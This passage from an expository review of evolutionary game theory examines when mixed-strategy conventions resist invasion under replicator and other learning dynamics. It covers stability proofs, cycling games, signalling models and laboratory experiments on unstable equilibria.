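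Finally, the experimenters have to meet each other. Weibull's chapter notes that a lone mutant in a finite population never meets its own kind, which changes the condition for stability. At the 60:40 equilibrium, a lone A player earns 2.4 on average, slightly less than the incumbents, who average 3.2 when they occasionally meet the A player. Two A players earn exactly as much as the incumbents, and three earn more, however large the population is. A lone B player also earns 2.4 on average, but this is more than the incumbents earn, because they average only 1.2 when they meet a B player.

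Experimenters who live or work close together can gain much more than they would under random matching. If 1% of the population play A and a tenth of their meetings are with each other, their payoff advantage is about 0.15 instead of 0.008. In a game with separate roles, such as buyer and seller, experimenters who change only what they do as buyers cannot gain in this way, because buyers never face other buyers.

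## What do payoff-monotone learning dynamics do near a convention?

A payoff advantage changes a population only through people who copy it, learn it or, in biology, inherit it. Models of this process give an equation for each strategy's share. Write zᵢ for the share of the population that plays pure strategy i, and z for the whole list of shares. Then

dzᵢ/dt = zᵢ gᵢ(z),

where gᵢ(z) is the growth rate of strategy i. The shares always sum to 1, so the growth rates, weighted by the shares, average zero. A strategy that nobody plays stays absent, because there is nobody to copy.

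### Classes of learning process

A process is payoff-monotone if strategies with higher payoffs have higher growth rates, so that gᵢ(z) > gⱼ(z) exactly when u(i, z) > u(j, z). Weibull uses two other conditions. A process is payoff-positive if every strategy that earns more than the population average grows and every strategy that earns less shrinks. It is weakly payoff-positive if, whenever some strategies earn more than the average, at least one of them grows. A footnote in *Evolutionary Dynamics May Eliminate All Strategies Used in Correlated Equilibria* (2009) lists four names that economists gave to payoff monotonicity between 1990 and 1996.

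Every payoff-positive or payoff-monotone process is weakly payoff-positive. In a payoff-monotone process, if some strategy earns more than average, payoffs differ, so growth rates differ, and the strategy with the highest payoff grows fastest. Since growth rates average zero, its growth rate must be positive.

However, a payoff-monotone process need not be payoff-positive. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, discuss a rule by which people copy a randomly chosen person whenever that person earns more, however small the difference. If 60% of a population earn 5, 20% earn 4 and 20% earn 0, the average is 3.8, so the strategy that earns 4 is above average. It still shrinks, because it gains members only from the 20% who earn 0 and loses them to the 60% who earn 5. Conversely, a payoff-positive process may let the second-best strategy grow faster than the best. With only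 two strategies, the three conditions coincide, because if the payoffs differ, one strategy is above average and the other below, and each condition requires the better one to grow.

### From imitation to the replicator equation

The best-known payoff-monotone process is the replicator dynamics, in which a strategy's growth rate is its payoff minus the population average:

dzᵢ/dt = zᵢ[u(i, z) − u(z, z)].

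Taylor and Jonker introduced the replicator dynamic in 1978 as a model of reproduction, in which payoffs are offspring and children inherit their parent's strategy. Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, derives the same equation from a rule of imitation. Members of the population occasionally get a chance to change strategy, and each then compares payoffs with one other member chosen at random. If the other member earns more, they copy that member's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Otherwise, they keep their own.

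Consider the traffic between strategies i and j. Players of j look at players of i at a rate proportional to zᵢzⱼ, and they switch only if i earns more. The flow from j to i is therefore zᵢzⱼ[u(i, z) − u(j, z)] if this is positive, and zero otherwise. The opposite flow follows the same formula with i and j exchanged. At most one of the flows is positive, and in either case strategy i's net gain from j is

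zᵢzⱼ[u(i, z) − u(j, z)].

Adding these flows over all j gives zᵢ[u(i, z) − Σⱼ zⱼu(j, z)], where the sum is the average payoff u(z, z). Each person following this rule compares two payoffs and doesn't need to know the average.

In the coordination game with A and B, if a share p of the population plays A, the equation becomes dp/dt = p(1 − p)(5p − 3). This share rises if it is above 60% and falls if it is below.

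Weibull's essay reviews several other accounts of learning that lead to the same equation. In a 1996 model by Jonas Björnerstedt and Weibull, people reconsider more often the less they earn, and then copy a random member of the population regardless of what that person earns. If the rate of reconsidering falls linearly with payoff, the model gives the replicator equation. Other versions give other payoff-positive processes. Their step from a finite population to an equation was heuristic, but Michel Benaïm and Weibull later made it rigorous.

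Karl Schlag asked in 1997 which rule people would choose if they could see only their own latest payoff and that of one other person. He looked for rules that never lower the expected payoff in any game, as long as the opponents' behaviour stays fixed. Under such rules, people either keep their own strategy or switch to the other person's. The best of these rules is to copy higher earners with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs. People sometimes copy a worse strategy that happened to do well, but because the probability is proportional, these mistakes cancel on average, and the net flow between two strategies depends only on the difference in their average payoffs. Schlag's result gives a reason to use the rule only to people with this little information and no memory.

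Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin model two fixed players who learn from their own experience. After using a strategy and receiving a payoff V, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a player moves the probability of that strategy a fraction δV of the way towards 1. As δ shrinks and the rounds speed up, the players' probabilities follow a two-population version of the replicator equation over any bounded time. In the long run the two models differ. If every choice gives the same payoff, the replicator equation leaves the probabilities unchanged, but a learner becomes more likely to repeat whichever strategy they happen to choose, and eventually plays only one.

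The imitation models have a similar limitation. Sandholm explains that over any fixed period, the shares in a large enough population almost certainly stay close to the equation's solution. This does not extend to an infinite period. If people always have some chance of switching to any strategy, a finite population eventually visits every possible state, including states far from a stable convention.

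### From a permanent advantage to takeover

Suppose that everyone plays either the convention x or the experimenters' strategy y, and that y earns more in every mix of the two, as it does when x is vulnerable to y. Let ε be the experimenters' share. Their growth rate and the incumbents' satisfy

ε g_y + (1 − ε) g_x = 0.

In a payoff-monotone process g_y is greater than g_x, so g_y must be positive and the experimenters' share ε always rises. If growth rates vary continuously with the shares, ε approaches 1 and the experimenters take over. It cannot level off at a lower share, because g_y has a positive minimum between the starting share and any such level. At that minimum rate or faster, ε would pass the level in finite time.

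Payoff monotonicity puts no limit on how long this takes, because multiplying all growth rates by the same positive number changes the speed and nothing else. Under the replicator equation, the experimenters' share grows at the rate ε(1 − ε) times their lead. When A players enter a population that plays the 60:40 mixture, their lead is 0.8ε, so

dε/dt = 0.8ε²(1 − ε).

Integrating shows that the time needed to get from one share to another is the increase in 1.25[ln(ε/(1 − ε)) − 1/ε] between them. The table compares this time with that of a group whose lead is 0.8 from the start. In one time unit, a strategy that earns 1 more than the average multiplies its share by about 2.7.

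| Change in the experimenters' share | Time if the lead is 0.8ε | Time if the lead is always 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.1% to 50% | 1,256 | 8.6 |
| From 1% to 50% | 128 | 5.7 |
| From 50% to 99% | 7.0 | 5.7 |

Experimenters take half of the 128 time units to grow from 1% to 2% of the population. When they are rare, their payoff advantage is tiny and few people meet one to copy.

The slow start depends on people copying whole mixed strategies. If 1% of the randomisers switch to A, the overall frequency of A rises to 60.4%, and when half have switched it is 80%. A polymorphic population, in which some people always play A and the others always play B, goes from 60.4% to 80% in about 3.5 time units. Nearly 40% of its members play B, and they can all gain by copying an A player, so the deviation from 60% grows exponentially from the start.

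### Why stable conventions hold

Evolutionary and neutral stability concern one kind of experimenter at a time, whereas a population may contain many strategies at once. To show that the population nevertheless stays near x, one can use a measure of its distance from x:

V(z) = Σ xᵢ ln(xᵢ/zᵢ),

where the sum runs over the pure strategies that x uses. This is known as relative entropy. It is zero when z = x and positive otherwise, and it grows without limit as any strategy that x uses dies out.

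As the population moves, only the zᵢ change, and the rate of change of ln zᵢ is the growth rate of strategy i. Under the replicator equation, therefore,

dV/dt = −Σ xᵢ[u(i, z) − u(z, z)] = −[u(x, z) − u(z, z)].

The population gets closer to x, as V measures it, exactly when x would earn more against the current population than the population earns on average.

An ESS x is locally superior, so u(x, z) > u(z, z) at every other state z near x. V therefore falls at each of these states, and a population that starts with a low enough V stays close to x. V cannot level off at a positive value, because it would still be falling there. The population therefore converges to x, which makes x asymptotically stable. If x uses every pure strategy, the inequality holds at all other states, and every population that starts with all the strategies present converges to x.

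At an NSS the inequality is weak. V never rises near x, so the population stays close but may not return, and x is Lyapunov stable. Bernhard Thomas proved this in 1985, and so did Bomze and Weibull (1995), in *Does Neutral Stability Imply Lyapunov Stability?*

In these theorems, x is a mix of people who play pure strategies. Hofbauer and Sigmund report a theorem by Ross Cressman for populations that also contain randomisers. It applies to any collection of types, pure or mixed, whose strategies can average out to x. If x is an ESS and the population's average behaviour starts near x, that average returns to x, though the mix of types may change. Only an ESS has this property for every such collection.

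### Rock-paper-scissors in motion

For the equal mixture in rock-paper-scissors, with a gain of w for a win and a loss of l for a defeat, the earlier formula for u(x, y) − u(y, y) gives the rate of change of V directly:

dV/dt = −½(w − l)[(z₁ − ⅓)² + (z₂ − ⅓)² + (z₃ − ⅓)²].

Here V equals −ln 3 − ⅓ ln(z₁z₂z₃), so it rises as the product of the three shares falls. In all three versions of the game the population circles, because rock loses share to paper, paper to scissors and scissors to rock. The sign of w − l determines whether the circles shrink.

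If w exceeds l, V falls and the population spirals in to equal shares. If w equals l, V is constant and the population follows a closed orbit. Starting from 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors, each move's share swings between 19% and 50% indefinitely. Over a full circuit, the logarithm of each share returns to its starting value, so each move earns zero on average. This is possible only if the shares average one third each. The equal mixture therefore describes the population's average behaviour over time, though the population never settles on it.

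If l exceeds w, V rises, and the population spirals outward towards a cycle in which nearly everyone plays rock, then paper, then scissors. It stays near each of these states longer than near the previous one, and Hofbauer and Sigmund note that even the time averages of the shares do not converge.

*A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point* (Chen, Yi and Ma, 2026) gives a test of this kind for any game with a single equilibrium that uses every pure strategy. The test uses a symmetric matrix built from the payoffs. If the matrix is positive definite, the equilibrium is an ESS and attracts every path on which all strategies are present. If it is positive semi-definite, the equilibrium is Lyapunov stable. If it is negative definite, every other path leads to the extinction of some strategy. For rock-paper-scissors, the matrix is w − l times the positive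 definite matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). For the coordination game with A and B, it is the single number −10, so the 60:40 mixture is unstable.

### Where populations can settle

Immanuel Bomze showed in 1986 that every Lyapunov stable state of the replicator dynamics is a symmetric Nash equilibrium. John Nachbar showed in 1990 that if a population starts with every strategy present and its shares converge, the limit is also such an equilibrium. Both results hold for the same reason. If z is not an equilibrium, some strategy earns more than the average at z and at states close enough to it. While the population stays near z, that strategy's share grows at a rate above some positive number. A share cannot grow like that forever, so the population must eventually move away from z. Weibull extended both results to every weakly payoff-positive process and to games with any number of players.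 They support Nash's mass-action interpretation, in which behaviour that settles down does so at an equilibrium.

The requirement that every strategy be present matters because a population can also stay unchanged when nobody in it plays a better strategy to copy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperators stays as it is until someone defects. With the earlier payoffs, defectors who start as one person in a million make up half the population after about 7 time units. A players at the 60:40 equilibrium need far longer, 1,256 time units from a start of 0.1%. Defectors spread faster because their payoff advantage does not depend on meeting other defectors.

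Nachbar's result also assumes that people copy entire strategies, including plans for situations that never arise. Weibull points out that if people learn only from the actions they encounter, a population may settle on something weaker than a Nash equilibrium.

Neither result implies neutral stability, and some equilibria that are not neutrally stable are nevertheless asymptotically stable.

### Beyond the replicator equation

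The results do not all carry over to other learning processes. The table covers games played in pairs.

| Result | Replicator equation | Other smooth payoff-monotone processes | Replicator dynamics in discrete rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable states, and limits of paths with all strategies present, are Nash equilibria | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strict equilibria are asymptotically stable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
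| ESSs are asymptotically stable | Yes | Proved for regular ESSs | Not if the steps are too large |
| NSSs are Lyapunov stable | Yes | Not always | Not always |

Cressman showed that, under mild smoothness conditions, the linear approximation of any payoff-monotone process near a rest point is proportional to that of the replicator equation. Whenever the linear approximation determines whether a state is stable, the answer is therefore the same for all these processes. The linear approximation does determine stability at a regular ESS, where every unused strategy earns strictly less than the strategies in use and the ESS inequality also holds in the linear approximation. Every strict equilibrium is regular, and so is every ESS that uses all the pure strategies.

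An ESS is irregular when an unused strategy earns just as much as those in use, as the first strategy does when everyone plays the second in the game of Ghatak and colleagues. This causes no problem with only two strategies, because all payoff-monotone processes then move in the same direction. In larger games, a linear test is unlikely to cover every case. Avramopoulos (2016) observes in *Evolutionary stability implies asymptotic stability under multiplicative weights* that if it did, P would equal NP. A computer can check the linear approximation quickly, but recognising an ESS is coNP-complete, even in games where both players always receive the same payoff.

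Neutral stability gives less protection. In rock-paper-scissors with gains and losses of 1, suppose that people abandon their strategy at a rate of e to the power of minus their payoff and then copy a random member of the population. Better strategies lose fewer members, so the process is payoff-monotone. When nearly everyone plays rock, the share of scissors players shrinks at a rate of 1.72, while the share of paper players grows at only 0.63, so rare moves become rarer with each circuit. Near the equal mixture, the linear approximation only rotates, but higher-order terms show that V rises over each circuit there too, so the population spirals away from the mixture even though it is neutrally stable. If people instead copy others at a rate of e to the power of the other person's payoff, the two rates are swapped and the population spirals inwards.

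Much less is known about populations that start far from the equilibrium. Hofbauer and Sigmund consider processes in which growth depends on an increasing function f of payoff. If f is not convex, then in some games an ESS that uses every strategy does not attract every population in which all strategies are present. If f is convex and the game has three strategies, such an ESS attracts all of these populations. Larger games were an open problem in 2003, and in 2015 Sandholm still listed global convergence as open for imitative dynamics other than the replicator dynamic. *Net gains in evolutionary dynamics* (2018) connects static and dynamic stability through a different condition. Rules such as switching to a best reply satisfy it, but imitation does not.

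### Learning in rounds

People often revise their behaviour at intervals, such as once a season, and conditions may change a good deal between revisions. In the discrete replicator dynamics, each round multiplies a strategy's share by 1 plus δ times its payoff, then rescales all shares to sum to 1. The step size δ measures how strongly people respond in a single round.

Any positive step δ destabilises the closed orbits of rock-paper-scissors. When gains equal losses, the three payoffs sum to zero and the population's average payoff is zero, so the shares need no rescaling. Each round multiplies the product of the shares by (1 + δu₁)(1 + δu₂)(1 + δu₃), where u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the payoffs. These three factors average 1, so their product is less than 1 unless all the payoffs are zero. V therefore rises in every round, and the population moves away from the neutrally stable mixture.

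An ESS remains stable if the steps are small enough. If players gain 2 for a win and lose 1 for a defeat, the linear approximation shows that the equal mixture attracts nearby populations when the step size δ is below 0.5 and repels them when it is above 0.5. Avramopoulos proved, again with relative entropy, that any ESS is asymptotically stable if the step size is chosen suitably in each round. He could not prove that, with a small constant step, an ESS that uses every strategy attracts all populations in which every strategy is present.

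With larger steps, the details of the learning rule begin to matter. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, compare three discrete models that all approach the replicator equation as the steps shrink. They apply them to congestion games with two choices, where each choice becomes less attractive as more people make it. The model of reproduction converges to equilibrium at any step size. Proportional imitation may converge, move away from the equilibrium or become chaotic, depending on where the equilibrium lies. The third model, exponential weights, multiplies each share by e to the power of δ times the payoff. At large steps, it makes every equilibrium unstable and almost always leads to chaos. *The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons* (2024) reports chaos under proportional imitation in a wide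 range of games.

Mailath's bargaining game shows the overshooting behind this. Bold traders get a higher payoff than cautious ones when fewer than half the traders are bold. Under exponential weights with a step of 5, so many traders switch to the strategy with the higher payoff that the other strategy does better in the next round. The share of bold traders ends up alternating between about 14% and 86%, although the equal mixture is an ESS. With a step below 4, the share returns to 50% after a small disturbance.

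### When payoffs do not come from pairs

The stability proofs also depend on people meeting in pairs, which gives every ESS a uniform invasion barrier and so makes it locally superior. On a congested road, or in games among larger groups, a strategy's payoff may not be linear in the population shares, and an ESS may have no uniform barrier. There may then be states arbitrarily close to x where the share of experimenters exceeds the barrier for their strategy, and V may rise there.

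Bomze and Weibull give an example with more general payoffs in which an ESS is not even Lyapunov stable. They propose replacing evolutionary stability with strong uninvadability, a stricter condition that implies asymptotic stability under the replicator dynamics, and neutral stability with strong unbeatability, which implies Lyapunov stability. Sandholm avoids the problem by requiring local superiority in the definition of an evolutionarily stable state, so the proof with V also applies when payoffs are nonlinear.

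## Does failing neutral stability always mean that the population leaves?

The population does not always leave. Experimenters may earn more than the incumbents while a third strategy earns even more. If some people already play that third strategy, its growth can return the population to where it started. An equilibrium in mixed strategies can therefore fail the test for neutral stability and still be asymptotically stable.

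### An equilibrium that fails the test and still attracts the population

The following game is an uneven form of rock-paper-scissors, in which strategy 3 is the best reply to strategy 1, 1 to 2, and 2 to 3.

| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses 1** | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| **Player chooses 2** | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| **Player chooses 3** | 5 | 0 | 4 |

Its only symmetric equilibrium is the mixture x = (3/18, 8/18, 7/18). Every strategy earns 43/18, or about 2.39, against x, so every strategy is a best reply and stability depends on b, which is how much more an experimenter earns than an incumbent when the partner is an experimenter. Strategy 3 earns 4 against itself, while x earns 68/18, or 3.78, against strategy 3. For this group b is 0.22, so x is not neutrally stable. For experimenters who play any strategy y, multiplying out the payoffs gives

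u(y, y) − u(x, y) = 3(y₁ − 3/18)(y₂ − 8/18).

Experimenters do better than the incumbents if they play strategies 1 and 2 both less often than the incumbents do, or both more often. Those who always play 1 do worse (b = −1.11), and so do those who always play 2 (b = −0.28).

Now suppose that nobody randomises, and that 3/18 of the population always play 1, 8/18 always play 2 and 7/18 always play 3. Change the shares of strategies 1 and 2 by small amounts h₁ and h₂, so that the share of strategy 3 changes by −h₁ − h₂. The payoffs of the three strategies then change by h₁ + 5h₂, −5h₁ − 4h₂ and h₁ − 4h₂, and the population average changes by −(5/3)h₁ − (5/2)h₂ to first order. Near the equilibrium, the replicator equation therefore becomes

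dh₁/dt = (4/9)h₁ + (5/4)h₂,

dh₂/dt = −(40/27)h₁ − (2/3)h₂.

The coefficients form a matrix with trace −2/9 and determinant 14/9. Its eigenvalues are (−1 ± 5√5 i)/9, or about −0.11 ± 1.24i. The imaginary part makes the population circle the equilibrium about once every 5 time units, and because the real part is negative, the circles shrink by about 43% each time. The equilibrium is therefore asymptotically stable. It is also asymptotically stable under every other smooth payoff-monotone process, since their linear approximations are all proportional to this one.

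The trace has a simple interpretation. It is the average of b over the three pure strategies, weighted by their shares at the equilibrium:

(3/18)(−1.11) + (8/18)(−0.28) + (7/18)(0.22) = −0.22.

With three strategies and a positive determinant, the population returns if this average is negative. Neutral stability is stricter, because it allows no strategy to have a positive b. In this game, strategy 3 does well against itself, but strategies 1 and 2 do badly enough against themselves to make the average negative. Near a neutrally stable strategy, the relative entropy V never rises. Here it rises during part of each circuit and falls by more during the rest.

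### Why a population of randomisers behaves differently

Suppose instead that everyone plays the mixture x until 1% switch to strategy 3. The experimenters then earn 2.405 and the incumbents 2.403. Someone who always played 2 would earn 2.415, because strategy 2 does best against strategy 3, which has become more common. But nobody always plays 2, so there is no such person to copy. The experimenters earn more than the incumbents in every mix of the two groups and eventually take over, although under the replicator equation they need about 460 time units to grow from 1% to 50%.

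The same shift in a population of pure strategists produces shares of 16.5%, 44% and 39.5%. Strategy 2 now earns the most, and 44% of the population play it, so the inward spiral begins with strategy 2 spreading at once and strategy 1 declining. Strategy 3 still grows slightly at first, but it soon declines too, because it earns 5 against strategy 1 and nothing against strategy 2.

Even among randomisers, strategy 3 succeeds only if nobody tries strategy 2. If a few people always played 2, their advantage over the incumbents would be 5.5 times that of the strategy 3 players. The strategy 3 players are therefore not the kind of entrants that Swinkels considers, and the equilibrium passes his test. The equal mixture in rock-paper-scissors also passes when losses exceed gains.

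The static and dynamic conditions agree again if people can copy, or offspring can inherit, a mixed strategy as a whole. Immanuel Bomze and Eric van Damme give a characterisation of this kind in *A dynamical characterization of evolutionarily stable states* (1993), using derived games, whose strategies are states of the original game. The simplest derived game has two strategies, x and an alternative y. In such a game, small groups of experimenters die out under the replicator equation exactly when they earn less than the incumbents, so x is an ESS if and only if it is asymptotically stable in every such game. Similarly, x is neutrally stable if and only if it is Lyapunov stable in all of them.

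When several kinds of experimenter enter together, some of them may stay for good even if x is an ESS. In Mailath's bargaining game, if 2% of the traders become permanently bold and 4% permanently cautious, the population settles under the replicator equation at about 2.8% of each, with 94% still randomising. Overall, traders are again bold half the time. Cressman's theorem guarantees that average behaviour returns in this way at an ESS, a property he calls strong stability. The mixture in the three-strategy game lacks this property, because in a population made up of x and strategy 3, average behaviour moves away from x.

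The appropriate model depends on what passes from one individual to another. An animal may inherit a tendency to escalate in half its fights. But a person who sees someone choose strategy 3 cannot see the probabilities behind the choice, so will more easily copy the choice itself.

Failing neutral stability is a more reliable sign that the population will leave when everyone plays the same pure strategy. If a pure strategy Y earns more than the convention X in every mix of the two, even a few Y players can take over, so X is not Lyapunov stable under any payoff-monotone process. The exceptions are pure conventions that only a mixed strategy can invade. Suppose that X earns 0 against every strategy and every strategy earns 0 against X. Y earns 4 against Z and −1 against itself, and Z earns −1 against both Y and itself. Experimenters who toss a coin between Y and Z earn 0.25 on average with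 one another, while incumbents earn 0 against them, so X is not neutrally stable. But if people copy only pure strategies, Z always does worse than X and dies out. Y does better than X only while there are enough Z players, so it dies out too, and the population returns to X.

### The case against relying on static tests

Biologists often model a situation as a game, find its ESSs, and treat these as the possible outcomes of evolution. Huttegger and Zollman (2010), in *The Limits of ESS Methodology*, accept the concept of an ESS but criticise this use of it. They argue that other states also matter, sometimes more than the ESSs, and that such states are common in games where players move in sequence.

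Their main example is the Sir Philip Sidney game, which Maynard Smith devised to study honest signalling between relatives. A sender is either needy or healthy and can send a signal, which lowers its payoff by c. A receiver can then give the sender a resource, which lowers the receiver's payoff by d and raises the sender's by a if it is needy or b if it is healthy. The two are related to degree k, so each player's payoff includes k times the other's.

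In the signalling equilibrium, only needy senders signal and receivers give only when they see a signal. It requires a ≥ c + kd ≥ b, so that signalling is worthwhile for needy senders but not for healthy ones. This equilibrium is the game's only known ESS. There are also pooling equilibria, in which nobody signals and receivers either always give or never give. If c is too small to keep senders honest (c < b − kd), there may be a hybrid equilibrium, in which healthy senders sometimes bluff and receivers sometimes ignore the signal.

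Huttegger and Zollman report that the pooling and hybrid equilibria are Lyapunov stable under the replicator dynamics when they exist. Almost all populations that start near the hybrid equilibrium spiral towards it. When the interests of sender and receiver conflict strongly, most starting points in their simulations lead to some form of pooling, and few lead to the signalling ESS. Under similar conflicts of interest, the hybrid equilibrium also appears to attract many more starting points than the signalling ESS.

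The pooling equilibria are neutrally stable, so a biologist who looked for neutrally stable strategies as well as ESSs would find them. The hybrid equilibrium is generally not neutrally stable, which makes it a biological counterpart to the three-strategy game. Suppose that everyone is sender and receiver equally often, and that experimenters bluff slightly more often, by δ, and respond to signals slightly more often, by η. A healthy sender's gain from bluffing changes by (b − kd)η, and a receiver's gain from responding changes in proportion to (kb − d)δ. When experimenters meet, their total advantage over incumbents is therefore proportional to

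δη(1 + k)(b − d).

Unless b and d are equal, some choice of signs for δ and η makes this positive. For example, if the resource is worth more to a healthy sender than it costs the receiver, a group can gain by both bluffing more and giving more.

Huttegger and Zollman do not think replacing evolutionary stability with neutral stability would solve the problem. Some Lyapunov stable states are not neutrally stable, and neutral stability is sometimes uninformative, as in a game where all strategies always earn the same and the population drifts. They also object more broadly that static tests cover only what happens near an equilibrium. A population that starts far away may never reach it, and fewer starting points may lead to an ESS than to a state that is not one.

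They give the best reply themselves. Static tests are much easier to apply than a full dynamic analysis, and an ESS is stable under a wide range of processes, whereas a basin of attraction is specific to one process. Their own results rest on the replicator dynamics, and they say it is unclear what would happen in finite populations or in populations where some individuals meet more often than others. This is a good reason to rely on an ESS when there is one, but a weaker reason to dismiss an equilibrium that fails the test, since the failure may matter only if whole mixed strategies can spread.

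### When the average settles and the population does not

Some equilibria are unstable, and the population keeps cycling around them. Such an equilibrium may still be a good guide to how often people choose each strategy over a long period. *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins, 2009) explains how this can happen when people learn by a form of fictitious play. In fictitious play, each person estimates from experience how often others choose each strategy and plays a best reply to that estimate.

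One of their examples is a version of rock-paper-scissors with payoff rows (0, −3, 1), (1, 0, −2) and (−3, 1, 0). Its equilibrium is (0.28, 0.31, 0.41). Beliefs approach a triangle around this equilibrium rather than converging to it. The triangle is named after Lloyd Shapley, who found the first such cycle in 1964, and its corners are (6, 1, 3)/10, (2, 6, 1)/9 and (1, 3, 9)/13. Along each side, everyone plays the same strategy until beliefs have moved far enough for another to become the best reply.

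The corners determine the time spent on each side. While everyone plays strategy 2, the believed frequency of strategy 1 decays exponentially from 6/10 to 2/9, which takes ln 2.7, or 0.99 time units. The side where everyone plays 3 takes 1.06 units, and the side where everyone plays 1 takes 0.84. Dividing each time by the total gives average frequencies of 0.29, 0.34 and 0.37 for strategies 1, 2 and 3. Benaïm and colleagues call this point the TASP, short for the time average of the Shapley polygon. It is close to the equilibrium, even though beliefs never settle there.

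Whether actual play averages out to the TASP depends on how people weigh their experience. If all past rounds count equally, each new round changes beliefs less than the one before. In this game, the total number of rounds played then grows about 18-fold during each circuit of the triangle. The most recent runs always make up most of the record, so the average never settles. If recent rounds count for more, beliefs move around the triangle at a steady speed, and the average over many circuits converges. This average approaches the TASP as people's memories lengthen and their choices become less noisy.

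Benaïm and colleagues use this to explain why average prices in several experiments on price competition were close to a mixed equilibrium that is unstable according to learning theory. When researchers re-examined the data from one of these experiments, they found clear cycles. Someone looking only at the averages would have concluded that the sellers had learned to play the equilibrium.

Heller accepts that neutral stability can be too demanding for this reason. In rock-paper-scissors with a gain of 1 and a loss of 2, he considers the equal mixture a plausible prediction of average behaviour, and he proposes a weaker condition that allows it. But the mixture can predict the average well without being a convention, because while the population cycles, one strategy usually does better than the others, and anyone who notices can gain by switching to it.

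A cycle can also be stable in its own right, in the sense that populations starting near it approach it. Chakraborty, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Oscillatory evolutionarily stable state and limit cycle in replicator dynamics*, look for a condition on payoffs that would identify such cycles, as the ESS condition does for single states. Let c(t) be a cycle with period τ, let y(t) be another path near it, and let ȳ(t) be the average of y over the preceding period. Their condition is that, averaged over one period,

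u(c(t), ȳ(t)) > u(y(t), ȳ(t)).

This condition is a version of local superiority in which the opponent's recent average replaces a fixed mixture. If the cycle shrinks to a point, the condition becomes the usual one for an ESS. Under the replicator equation, the concept applies only to games with at least four strategies, because smaller games have no isolated cycles.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that any cycle meeting the condition is asymptotically stable, but not every asymptotically stable cycle meets it. By trial and error, they found two four-strategy games that differ only in the payoffs against the third strategy. Both games have a stable cycle, but only one cycle meets the condition. So a static test can again miss a state that attracts the population.

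The definition still needs some repair. They state it for every mutant path, but a mutant who constantly plays the cycle's average mixture earns as much as the residents, so no cycle could satisfy the strict inequality. The definition makes sense only if y is limited to paths that the replicator equation produces, which is how they check their examples. Their proof should also measure distance from the cycle as a whole. They look at the population once per period and treat a point on the cycle as a resting point that attracts its neighbours, but every other point on the cycle also returns to itself after one period. They leave open how to define evolutionary stability for populations that fluctuate chaotically.

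### Laboratory tests

Several experiments have compared mixed equilibria that learning theory predicts are stable with others it predicts are unstable. In all of them, whole groups learned a game from the beginning, and no experiment introduced a few experimenters after a convention was established. They therefore test the learning theory behind the invasion argument more directly than they test an invasion.

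In *A Simple Test of Learning Theory*, Engle-Warnick and Hopkins (2006) had 128 students in Montreal play in fixed pairs for 100 rounds. Each person could see only their own payoffs. Some pairs played a game of opposed interests, whose mixed equilibrium should be stable, and others played a variant of rock-paper-scissors, whose equilibrium should be unstable if the stakes are high enough. Both games had high-stakes and low-stakes versions.

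The equilibrium frequencies in the rock-paper-scissors game are 0.28, 0.33 and 0.39. Players averaged 0.29, 0.36 and 0.35 with low stakes, and 0.31, 0.35 and 0.34 with high stakes. Average play settled down in all four treatments, so an observer might again have concluded that everyone had learned the equilibrium. But in all four, players tended to choose the best reply to their opponent's previous move. In the second half of the session, the two players' choices became more correlated in high-stakes rock-paper-scissors and less correlated in the supposedly stable games. This fits the theory, but Engle-Warnick and Hopkins did not consider the differences strong enough to rule out that all the games behave alike.

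The experiment also provides little evidence about neutral stability in a single population. In one large population, the equilibrium of this rock-paper-scissors game would be an ESS. The theory predicts instability only because the two players in a pair learn separately.

Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2010), in *Testing the TASP*, dealt with both problems. They matched players at random within groups of 12 and chose games in which the cycle and the equilibrium have very different averages. They added a fourth strategy, Dumb, to rock, paper and scissors. Dumb is never the best reply to any pure strategy. It earns 90 against each of the other three and 0 against itself, and the others earn 20 against it. In the unstable game, a win earns 120, a draw 90 and a defeat 0. In the stable game, a win earns 150, a draw 60 and a defeat 0.

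In both games the only equilibrium is to play Dumb half the time and rock, paper and scissors a sixth of the time each. This mixture is an ESS in the stable game but is not even neutrally stable in the unstable one. In the unstable game, experimenters who play Dumb half the time and rock the other half earn 5 more against each other than incumbents earn against them. Fictitious play then leads away from the equilibrium to a cycle among rock, paper and scissors in which nobody plays Dumb.

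There were 144 participants in 12 sessions, nearly all of them 80 rounds long. 100 points were worth $5 in the high-pay treatments and $2 in the low-pay treatments. The table shows how often people played Dumb.

| Treatment | All rounds | Last five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable game, high pay | 26.3% | 35.6% |
| Unstable game, low pay | 36.8% | 43.9% |
| Stable game, high pay | 37.8% | 42.8% |
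| Stable game, low pay | 42.0% | 42.8% |

Dumb was least common in the unstable game with high pay, as the theory predicted. Cason and colleagues estimated its long-run frequency there at 26%, significantly below the equilibrium's 50%. The estimates for the other three treatments did not differ significantly from 50%. The difference between the stable and unstable games was significant with high pay but not with low pay. Neither Nash equilibrium nor quantal response equilibrium, a version that allows for noisy choices, predicts any difference between the two games.

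Players also reported what they expected others to do. In three of the treatments, these expectations changed 20% to 27% less from round to round in the second half of the session than in the first. In the unstable game with high pay, they changed only 2% less.

But Dumb did not disappear, although the TASP predicts that it will, and people played it more often over time in every treatment. Six longer sessions, with another 72 people and 160 rounds, gave a similar result. In their second half, people played Dumb 33% to 40% of the time in the unstable game and more often in the stable one.

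The theory predicts a cycle only if people respond strongly enough to differences in payoff. On the scale that Cason and colleagues use, the threshold is about 0.17, but their average estimates for the players are all below 0.07. Fictitious play also requires people to learn from the payoffs that other choices would have brought them. The players hardly did this, and learned mainly from the payoffs they received. So the stability of the equilibrium seems to have affected behaviour, but the model that predicted this effect describes the players' learning poorly.

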